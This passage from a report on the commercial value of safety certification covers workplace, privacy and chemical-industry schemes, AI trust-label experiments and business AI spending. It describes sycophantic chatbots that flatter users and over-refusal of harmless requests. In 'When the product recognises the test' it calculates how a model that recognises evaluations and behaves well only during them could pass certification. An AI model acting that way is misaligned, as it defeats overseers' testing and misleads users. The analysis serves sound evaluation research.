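| Minor, construction only | 104.6 | 185.6 |
| Serious, construction only | 0.64 | 5.33 |

Across all industries, the only statistically significant difference was in fatal accidents, which were more frequent at certified firms. A few small firms could explain this, because the figures average each firm's own rate. One death at a firm with ten employees would add about 0.05 to the certified average, as much as the entire average for uncertified firms.

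Across 51 industries, those with higher rates of minor or serious accidents also tended to have a larger share of certified firms (a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match). Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in dangerous industries face more pressure to look responsible, and that some adopt the standard mainly for their image.

This makes the certificate look worse than it is for most buyers, who choose between firms in the same industry. A hospital that needs a new wing, for example, chooses between builders. Certified builders had 44 per cent fewer minor accidents than uncertified ones, and the gap in serious accidents was even larger. But certified builders were also bigger, and bigger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents whether or not they were certified. When the researchers adjusted for size and broad sector, certified firms still had slightly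 fewer minor accidents, but there was no clear difference in serious ones.

The survey covered a single period, so it can't show whether certification changed anything. Its data may also be unreliable, because managers supplied it in interviews and the researchers could check only some of it against other records. A third of the farming and fishing businesses in the sample counted as certified, which seems high for a voluntary standard.

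### A privacy seal on untrustworthy websites

In the experiment with online retailers described earlier, visitors were more likely to buy when they saw a trust seal. But in at least one large scheme, sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a unique email address and counted the junk mail that address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

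Edelman studied about half a million popular sites. By SiteAdvisor's measure, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (5.4 per cent), compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without the seal. Certified sites also did worse when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, so the gap doesn't seem to be only because certified sites were more complicated and gave the software more to test.

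Economists call this adverse selection: bad firms are more likely than good ones to seek the certificate. As the theory section explained, a certificate separates good firms from bad ones only if bad firms find it expensive to get. Edelman reports that TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, and that one of its rules, that sites let users unsubscribe from emails, was already a legal requirement. An untrustworthy site could probably get the seal almost as easily as a good one, and it had a greater need to reassure visitors.

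The scheme also admitted less trustworthy sites as it grew. Edelman applied recent ratings to the old membership lists and found that none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 per cent of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure covers all members, including less popular sites.) Because the ratings are recent, the trend does not show that early members deteriorated. He suggests that if users learn slowly, good early members can give a seal a reputation that later benefits worse sites.

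TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it got the seal. It also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had highlighted was on its customer list by mistake and had never been certified. If the list had other mistakes, Edelman's figures could be slightly wrong.

TRUSTe had a stronger argument about what the seal covered, because its rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send. A test address given to one certified site, which offered "free" gifts, received 485 emails a week. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may have kept every promise it made. But most visitors never read the rules and probably took the seal as a sign that a site would treat them decently.

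### Chemical companies that checked themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the chemical industry fell. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that all its members had to adopt. Members assessed their own progress at first, so Responsible Care wasn't yet a certificate in this report's sense, but it is a useful example of a scheme with no outside inspector.

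King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of its size and type. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. From 1990, members also cleaned up more slowly than non-members, though this difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between firms.

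The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. The association had a policy of expelling members that persistently broke the rules, but had never expelled one.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. They used factors that influence membership but shouldn't directly change a plant's pollution, such as regulatory pressure on the firm's other plants. They studied 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found no reduction in pollution per employee. The margin of error ran from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise, so a large improvement is unlikely.

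### Safer members that still look worse

A scheme can prevent accidents even if its members aren't safer than other firms. Suppose ten dangerous plants have ten accidents each a year, and ten ordinary plants have six each. The dangerous plants join a scheme and cut their accidents to eight each. The scheme has prevented 20 accidents a year, but a buyer who compares members with non-members will still find that members have more accidents.

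Responsible Care may have worked this way for accidents, though not for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method to study 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

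The two estimates are far apart, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But it makes sense that the scheme would reduce accidents more than pollution. An explosion damages the company's own plant and stops production, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Members may have used the scheme's advice where it saved them money.

King and Lenox also raise the possibility that Responsible Care improved non-members more than members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years they studied, and non-members began improving faster after 1990. The scheme may have drawn attention to firms that hadn't joined, although other pressures on the industry could also explain the change.

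Buyers have no reason to pay more for a certificate that only brings bad firms up to the average. Such a scheme might benefit the public a lot without bringing its members any extra sales.

3E reports that, by the trade association's own comparison, its members are three times safer than other chemical companies. Members and nonmembers may differ in size and in what they make, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gap Responsible Care caused.

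### When an accurate certificate wins few customers

A certificate can identify better firms and still win few customers. If accredited health insurance plans gave better care on average, but some of the worst plans were accredited too, accreditation would be useful information that many people couldn't act on.

Most Americans with private insurance get it through an employer, which decides which plans to offer. Someone whose employer offers only one plan can't use accreditation to choose between plans. The employer could, but it would need accreditation to reliably exclude bad plans.

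Other buyers can judge much of the quality for themselves. Parents choosing a childcare centre can visit it, talk to other families and see how their own child behaves after a week there, so accreditation may add little to what they already know.

The heater certificate was therefore worth $6 only to a buyer who knew nothing else about the heaters. A buyer who already knew which makers were careful would pay nothing for it, even though 80 per cent of certified heaters were safe. Childcare accreditation may be more useful for rare dangers that parents can't see on a visit, such as poor fire precautions, but only if inspectors check for them.

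### What credible schemes have in common

Edelman also studied a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, an American network that handles complaints about businesses. Of the 287 BBBOnLine-certified sites in his sample, 3 (1 per cent) were untrustworthy. The sample is too small to prove that BBBOnLine's members were better than average, but it doesn't show that they were worse, as it did for TRUSTe's.

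| Scheme | Who checked | What the rules required | How members compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001 | Outside auditors | Safety procedures | Fewer injuries in the US and fewer severe accidents in Denmark; only a loose link in Spain |
| TRUSTe | Mainly the sites themselves | A privacy policy and a complaints process | More than twice as likely to be untrustworthy |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | The certifier, in detail | Privacy rules and a good record on complaints | Less likely to be untrustworthy, but this could be chance |
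| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The firms themselves | Management practices, with no set level of pollution | More polluting |

Applicants paid both privacy certifiers, and the maximum annual fees were similar ($7,999 for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine), so who pays doesn't explain these differences. Being paid by applicants gives a certifier a reason to be lenient, as the theory section explained, but BBBOnLine seems to have resisted that incentive. Edelman credits its detailed evaluations and its requirement that applicants belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own standards.

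Independent inspection looks more important, since the two schemes with the worst results relied mainly on firms to assess themselves. But it isn't always enough. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the chemical association was answering its critics with a new management system and outside checks on security. The association made third-party certification compulsory for members from 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect of certification on accidents.

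Accidents at chemical plants are rare, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Members might also have started improving before the deadline. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an auditor will fix a weak scheme.

Penalties matter too, because a firm that can't lose its certificate has little reason to keep meeting the standard. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and hadn't required any member to change anything in response. TRUSTe disputed this and said that complaints had led it to expel at least one company, Gratis Internet.

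King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a scheme run by the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice passed its assessments to the government regulator, and in one case the regulator shut a plant down. Nuclear companies therefore had good reason to take the institute's inspectors seriously, even though the institute couldn't close a plant.

A scheme should ideally check results as well as paperwork, though an audit of procedures can sometimes identify safer firms, as with OHSAS 18001. Results are easiest to check when harm is common and somebody records it. Researchers could measure Responsible Care's effect on pollution because American law made plants report their emissions. When disasters are rare, even careless firms may go years without one, so a certifier has to rely on tests and inspections of whatever might cause a disaster.

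Strict checks also limit how many firms a scheme can certify. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applications when it stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because too few sites had joined. The Better Business Bureau's other seal, for reliability, involved less scrutiny and had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy. Few firms will choose the stricter certificate if customers reward both equally, unless a large buyer requires it.

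## Experiments on certified and safer AI

Few AI products carry a certificate that ordinary users would recognise, so researchers have mostly tested labels on invented products. In some experiments, a label raised people's trust in an AI system and their stated willingness to use it, but in others it changed almost nothing. People also like some kinds of safer behaviour much more than others. They want accurate and secure systems, but they tend to rate an AI higher when it flatters them and lower when it refuses a request.

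### Labels that raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults to imagine AI in everyday situations. Each person picked one high-stakes case, such as a medical diagnosis or a loan application, and one low-stakes case, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in the AI and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. They then read about a real Swiss label for digital services that covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label.

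Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes cases and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8 and 5 points. But every participant rated the AI both before and after an explanation of the label, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The study also had no control group that rated the AI twice without seeing a label, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from asking again.

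*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly choosing who saw a label. In the first two experiments, people considered applying for a job through a fictional AI system that screened applicants. On a scale from 1 to 7, the label raised their intention to use such systems by 1.1 points in the first experiment (128 people) and by more than 2 points in the second (232 people). The researchers recruited both groups through social media and direct messages. The gain was only about 0.6 points in the third experiment, whose 846 participants roughly matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity.

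The third experiment also tested how a label affects competitors. After rating one AI system, participants rated another that had no certificate. Those who had just seen a certified system rated their intention to use the uncertified one at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 3.3 among the other participants. A certificate might therefore hurt rivals as well as help its owner. However, the researchers told participants that the second system had not received a certificate, and shoppers are rarely told this.

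### Labels that made no difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally didn't affect people's trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals for formally verified systems, although they understood those seals least.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay et al., 2025) describes a theory that could reconcile these results. Labels may help most when people trust a system moderately. People don't need reassurance about an AI they already trust, and a seal probably won't make them trust one they consider hopeless. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski et al., 2025) gives a one-sided version, in which labels raise trust only up to a certain level.

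Scharowski and colleagues' results seem to fit, because the low-stakes AI started with more trust and gained less from the label. But it also started closer to the scale's maximum of 100. For both low and high stakes, the label closed a little under a fifth of the gap between the first rating and 100, so this limit could explain the difference without any theory about moderate trust. De Almeida and colleagues found no clear difference between high and low stakes.

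The issuer may matter more. If people don't know the certifier, they have to trust it as well as the lab, so a lab that chose a cheap, obscure certifier might get nothing for its money.

### An imaginary inheritance

Tausch and colleagues' own experiment is a harder test for both explanations. It is also one of the few label studies that went beyond ratings and asked people to commit money, although the money was imaginary.

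In one experiment, 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest for them. The rest would lose value to inflation in an ordinary account. Each participant was randomly assigned either a certified human adviser or one of three versions of the same robo-adviser, an AI that invests on the client's behalf. One version came with no information about quality checks, one had a certificate from TÜV, the German inspection organisation best known for testing cars, and one had been "mathematically verified". Mathematical, or formal, verification means proving that a system meets a stated rule for every possible input, such as never recommending a risky portfolio to a cautious client.

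| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

People trusted the three robo-advisers almost equally, and the differences in how much they invested could easily be due to chance. The verified adviser's high median of €65,000 is weak evidence of an effect, because people favoured round sums and their answers varied enormously, so a few different answers could change the median a lot.

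The experiment can't rule out that certificates help. With about 130 people per group and answers this spread out, the certificate's true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about €5,000 to a rise of about €10,000, which would be valuable to a bank.

The result may be due to the description of the certified adviser, which added that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. That is a fair account of what an audit of procedures can promise, but it may have cancelled much of the reassurance. Moderate trust doesn't explain the result, because the adviser without a certificate scored 3.16 out of 5, close to the middle of the scale, where a label should have helped most. An unfamiliar issuer doesn't explain it either, since most Germans know TÜV.

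Another possible reason is that participants, who had nothing to gain or lose, gave little attention to the adviser's credentials. The sums are only stated preferences, and Tausch and colleagues plan a new version with incentives to make the decision matter.

In the second part of the experiment, participants learned that the adviser had either gained 10 per cent a year for five years or lost 3 per cent a year. They rated the adviser's dependability at 4.9 out of 7 after a gain and 3.4 after a loss, even though the researchers had told them that market conditions were partly responsible. Learning these results changed their opinions far more than a certificate or a mathematical proof had. Users of an AI product see its results every day, so a certificate may matter mainly before they have tried it.

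A certificate could make people lose more trust when a system fails, because it raises their expectations. OwnYourAI, which sells AI services, summarises research in which trust fell more sharply when a certified system proved unreliable than when an uncertified one did. A vendor's summary is weak evidence, and Tausch and colleagues expected the same effect but found no clear sign of it.

### What people would pay or choose

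*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light for trustworthiness. Trust and intention to use rose with each step from red to green. Asked directly about price, people said they would pay more for a product with a better light, but they saw only two labels side by side and had nothing else to compare, which probably inflated their answers. An earlier experiment, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), found similar results with a similar label that covered only data security and privacy.

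People rated products with no label about the same as products with a yellow light. As with the smart speakers in the section on surveys, a company with a "red" product would therefore do better without a voluntary label, and one with a "yellow" product would gain little by paying for it. The label also didn't change people's opinion of the brand. This suggests that certifying one product may not help an AI lab sell its others, although participants saw each brand with its label only once.

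*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* used bids instead of ratings. Participants tended to bid more for a label describing how an AI shopping tool handled their data than the information was worth to them. This is encouraging for sellers of privacy, but the label unrealistically guaranteed that the data would not leak.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) measured how people choose among competing AI systems. In tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten systems, some of them bad. Some participants saw no information about quality, and others saw each system's accuracy.

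People who saw the accuracy scores were good at avoiding bad systems, and their results improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But they didn't delegate more decisions in total. Another group saw full information about every system and still delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten. By not delegating everything, they missed out on about a fifth of what they could have gained.

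The scores therefore moved users from bad AI to good AI without creating more demand for AI. If real buyers behaved like this, a certificate that proved accuracy would mainly help a good lab take customers from a worse one, as with the two kettle makers. The experiment gives an optimistic estimate of even this shift, because participants could see all the systems' scores in one place and didn't have to wonder whether the scores were true.

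### Why users like a flatterer

A sycophantic AI agrees with its users even when they are wrong. This can do harm, for example by encouraging someone to continue a pointless quarrel, but the flattered user may think the AI is working very well.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) summarise several earlier experiments on sycophantic AI in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI trusted it more, thought its answers were better and were less willing to make peace than people who used a franker one. Work by Rathje and colleagues (2025) also suggests that users tend to prefer a sycophantic AI to one that pushes back.

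Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether a warning would help. They had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. One group saw no warning. Another saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, a third read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that such agreement could damage their relationships and well-being.

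The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered trust and the stated wish to use the chatbot again. The larger of the two effects on the wish to return was 0.15 standard deviations. At that size, a person who saw the warning would be less keen to return than a person who did not about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the warning had no effect.

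The warnings hardly reduced the chatbot's influence. People remained about as sure they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. A company that added this warning would lose a little loyalty and gain almost no safety. Making the chatbot franker would protect users better, but the earlier experiments suggest they might like it less.

However, short tests may exaggerate how much people want flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model was too flattering. The company later said that people who tested the update before release had seemed to like it. An experiment with a single conversation can't measure whether people who enjoy a few compliments would want to work with a flatterer every day.

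### When safety looks like a refusal

Suppose an AI assistant gets 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A safeguard blocks nine of these but also wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the harmless requests. Of the roughly 109 refusals, about 100 go to people who meant no harm. The other nine go to people who wanted the dangerous answer and won't value being refused it. Anyone who would have been hurt never learns that the safeguard protected them, and may not be a customer.

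Most users may see even a good safeguard as a fault. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two AI models and vote for the one they prefer. Refusals on ethical grounds won significantly less often than ordinary answers, and less often than refusals for technical reasons. Voters were more forgiving when the request was plainly sensitive or the refusal gave a detailed explanation. Votes on a free website don't show how many paying customers would cancel a subscription over a refusal.

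The way a model declines a request also affects how people react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 480 people judge different responses to requests that a model might refuse. Giving general information without the dangerous details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People's reasons for asking made little difference to how they felt about the response.

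A lab can therefore reduce the inconvenience a safeguard causes without weakening it. If the assistant in the example wrongly refused 0.1 per cent of harmless requests instead of 1 per cent, it would turn away about ten innocent people instead of 100 and still block the same nine dangerous requests. Customers would notice that improvement, so it is one of the easier kinds of safety work to justify commercially.

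### The kinds of safety users want

AI safety includes more than refusals and blunt advice. An assistant is also safer if it makes fewer mistakes, keeps its users' data private and behaves consistently from day to day, and its users benefit from this.

Scharowski and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of each part of the Swiss label. Security came first with an average of 88 out of 100, followed by data protection with 85, fair treatment with 81 and reliability with 77. But only 55 per cent agreed that the label dealt with their concerns about AI. In separate interviews, some people wanted to know how often the system was right, which the label didn't cover.

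Erlei and colleagues' participants acted on that information when they had it. In the robo-adviser experiment, people who considered their adviser more dependable also entrusted it with more money (a correlation of 0.45). That doesn't prove that seeing the adviser as dependable caused the larger investments, since people who like the idea of a robo-adviser may both rate it as more dependable and invest more.

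Users can only reward accuracy that they can see. Erlei and colleagues showed a score next to each system. Someone asking a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend has no such score, and may mistake the chatbot's agreement for good judgement. A lab has a better chance of being paid for accuracy in work such as programming, where customers often see a wrong answer fail. The commercial case is weakest for safeguards that protect people other than the customer, because the customer sees only the refusal.

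### Testing it on customers who pay

None of these experiments followed paying business customers or observed continued use. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people whether they would return but didn't check whether they did.

Companies may react to certificates differently from the public, since a purchasing manager, for example, has to defend the choice to colleagues. Tausch and colleagues suggest repeating their study with professionals, such as people who buy robo-advisers for banks. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people closer to this group, mostly developers and other technical staff. The interviewees liked simple labels that compared AI models' performance and energy use, and one said the label helped him decide immediately. But these weren't safety labels, nobody bought anything, and five of the 16 had worked with at least one of the researchers before.

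An AI company could test whether its certificate wins customers by showing it to a random half of the businesses that visit its sales page, then counting how many in each half sign a contract and how many renew it. Suppose 5 per cent normally sign and the certificate raises that to 6 per cent. The company would need roughly 8,000 visitors in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A firm that sells subscriptions to small businesses online could reach that number, but a firm that negotiates with 200 large banks could not, and those banks are probably the customers most likely to ask for a certificate.

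## Market records from AI companies

Customers of AI companies spend real money, unlike most participants in the label experiments. But no lab has published its sales with and without a certificate, so the records can only show whether customers favour a lab known for safety. On one index of business payments, Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety, now has more paying business customers than OpenAI, though its skill at programming explains this better than its caution does. When a dispute over military use brought its principles wide news coverage, consumers rushed to its app for at least a month, while the US government stopped buying from the company.

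### What an AI company can be certified for

Auditors for ISO 42001, the management-system standard for AI, check whether a company has identified risks, set controls, arranged human oversight and made someone accountable.

Anthropic announced that it had earned the certificate in January 2025. Much smaller firms hold it too. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Revio, an Australasian firm that advises clients on AI risk. Its founder said he didn't want to ask clients to do something the firm hadn't done itself. That is a good reason for a consultant to get certified, but it is little evidence of whether a chatbot maker would gain customers.

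Lagonsin says customers and regulators are pressing companies to show how they govern AI. He also cites a KPMG and University of Melbourne survey in which 83 per cent of Australians said they would be more willing to trust AI given assurances such as adherence to international standards. Like NSF's poll on water filters, the survey is equally weak evidence about sales.

AI labs warn of severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting against its developers' wishes. An ISO 42001 auditor can check that a lab has a procedure for assessing these risks, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

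AIUC-1 is closer to a product mark. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such as issuing refunds instead of only answering questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company created the standard and links it to insurance. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, testers try to make the agent misbehave, and BSI audits the company's controls. The likely applicants are companies that sell agents to other businesses, and those businesses and their insurers are the most likely to ask for the certificate.

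Like the fire insurers behind the UL mark, an insurer of AI agents has reason to care about the losses it covers, such as leaked credit card numbers or mistaken refunds. It has little commercial reason to demand protection against harm far beyond the policy limit, because its own loss stops there. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its public share offering that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

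Connecticut has a pilot of independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check AI systems. The pilot is too new to have a sales record. Verification could benefit a company even if no customer had heard of it, if it helped in court or in bidding for public contracts. Whether the pilot addresses severe risks will depend on what the organisations have to check.

### Evaluators who issue no certificate

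Labs have also started to give outsiders far more access than a certifier usually gets. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto the reports.

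OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators examine severe risks directly, but they publish findings rather than certificates. That may be better for safety, because a report can describe a serious weakness that a pass would hide. It is less convenient for selling, because a purchasing manager can require a certificate in one line of a contract but would have to read METR's report and decide how much each problem mattered to her company.

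### When the product recognises the test

A certificate based on testing assumes that the product will behave the same way for the customer as it did for the tester. Unlike heaters, AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and they may behave better when they do, as *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Suppose an unsafe model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 2 per cent of the time otherwise. A certifier runs 1,000 tests and passes only models that behave well in all of them. If the model recognised none of the tests, it would misbehave about 20 times and almost certainly fail. If it recognised 950, it could misbehave only in the other 50, and it would pass certification about 36 per cent of the time. If it recognised 990, it would pass about 82 per cent of the time.

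If a model recognises safety tests and behaves well only during them, an unsafe lab can easily earn the certificate. The certificate then no longer distinguishes safe labs from unsafe ones, even if nobody at the lab intended to cheat.

Buying the product off the shelf, as Stiftung Warentest does, wouldn't solve this problem, because the model that customers use could also detect that it was being tested. Certifiers could make their tests more realistic, or examine how the model behaves with real users after release. Papakonstantinou and colleagues favour continuous monitoring, partly because models and the ways people use them keep changing. But this monitoring would require access to customers' conversations, which many businesses would presumably resist.

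Management-system certificates have the same problem. An auditor can confirm that a lab ran all the safety tests its procedures require, but the results are unreliable if the tests are poor.

### Which labs businesses pay

The best public data on business customers come from Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company. Each month it publishes the share of its business customers that paid each AI company.

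| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The January figures are from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported the change of leader in April. The later figures are from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist.

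The jump between April and June is partly misleading, because Ramp changed how it tracks AI vendors at about that time, as it explains in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. OpenAI's share apparently rose 7 points in two months, although VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) put OpenAI's growth over the previous year at 0.3 per cent. The new method probably accounts for much of that rise, and for some of Anthropic's.

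Ramp's customers are also disproportionately start-ups and technology firms, which are likely to buy many programming tools. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that the index counts any payment during the month, so a firm with a single subscription counts as much as one that spends millions.

Many firms buy from both labs. The October shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent must have paid both. That is half of the firms buying AI. A company that admires Anthropic's caution can add Claude, Anthropic's AI model, without giving up ChatGPT, so Anthropic can gain customers without OpenAI losing them.

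Anthropic's lead is bigger in dollars. SaaStr reports that Anthropic received 60.5 per cent of what businesses using Ramp spent on AI tokens in the week ending 23 October. Tokens are small pieces of text, and labs charge for heavy use by the token.

Ramp estimates that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In September the typical firm in that group spent $9,568 per employee on AI, while the median firm spent $15.70. At those rates, a lab would need about 600 ordinary firms to replace one heavy user with the same number of employees. A certificate that reassured thousands of cautious small firms would add little to a lab's revenue unless heavy users valued it too.

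Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Despite this growth, it went from a $974 million profit in the second quarter to a $567 million operating loss in the third, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Consumers still prefer other labs to Anthropic. Pearl (2026), in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, reports that ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell from more than 50 per cent in January to 46.4 per cent on 31 May. But Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reports that it still had over a billion monthly users and that consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. The Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive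 as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. If a reputation for safety wins customers, it seems to work much better with companies than with consumers.

### Does safety explain Anthropic's growth?

In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes "synergies" between safety research and building models that companies want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". A manager at Salesforce, which sells business software, gave some support for this view, saying that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure.

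Most of the other customers in Kahn's article had different reasons. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for its coding ability. IBM liked how it handled old programming languages, and Microsoft found it better at spreadsheets and presentations. Novo Nordisk, a drug company, compared many models and built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. A few magazine examples can't show how common each reason is, but companies with a choice of models seem to have talked mostly about how well the models worked.

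Payment records also point to programming. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. SaaStr reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, business users who didn't use Claude Code, the company's programming tool, spent an average of less than $75 a month. The top 5 per cent of those who used it spent roughly 20 times as much.

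Safety could still be a reason for choosing Anthropic. A programming agent can run for hours, so engineers would probably account for most spending whichever lab they preferred. A company might also choose Claude because it worries about giving an agent access to its code. But engineers can judge the code a model writes much more easily than the model's chance of causing a disaster.

Anthropic had other advantages too. Amazon invested in it and built Claude into the world's largest cloud service, so many companies could use Claude where they already kept their data. The consulting firms Deloitte and Cognizant helped sell it to their clients. Anthropic grew in 2025 even though rival models were considerably cheaper. Kahn attributes customers' willingness to pay more to their wish for even a slight gain in accuracy on important tasks.

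The ISO 42001 certificate can't be credited with much of Anthropic's growth either. Anthropic announced it in January 2025 and introduced Claude Code a month later. Over the next year, the share of businesses using Ramp that paid Anthropic rose from about one in 25 to one in five. The two events were too close together to separate their effects in this data, but Claude Code is the more likely cause, given the spending on it.

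The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 is more informative. Anthropic added $5.4 billion to its quarterly revenue, compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Kharazian blames falling prices for most of the slowdown in spending by heavy users, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40 per cent less per task than the model before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality, and mentions problems with data retention. Nothing suggests that Anthropic became less known for safety over the summer. Its sales therefore seem to have followed price and quality, although its reputation for safety might still have raised them.

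Part of the disagreement is about what "safety" means. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers like Claude because it does what they ask. If safety includes that kind of reliability, it helps sell Claude as it would any product, but that doesn't show that customers will pay to prevent a biological attack.

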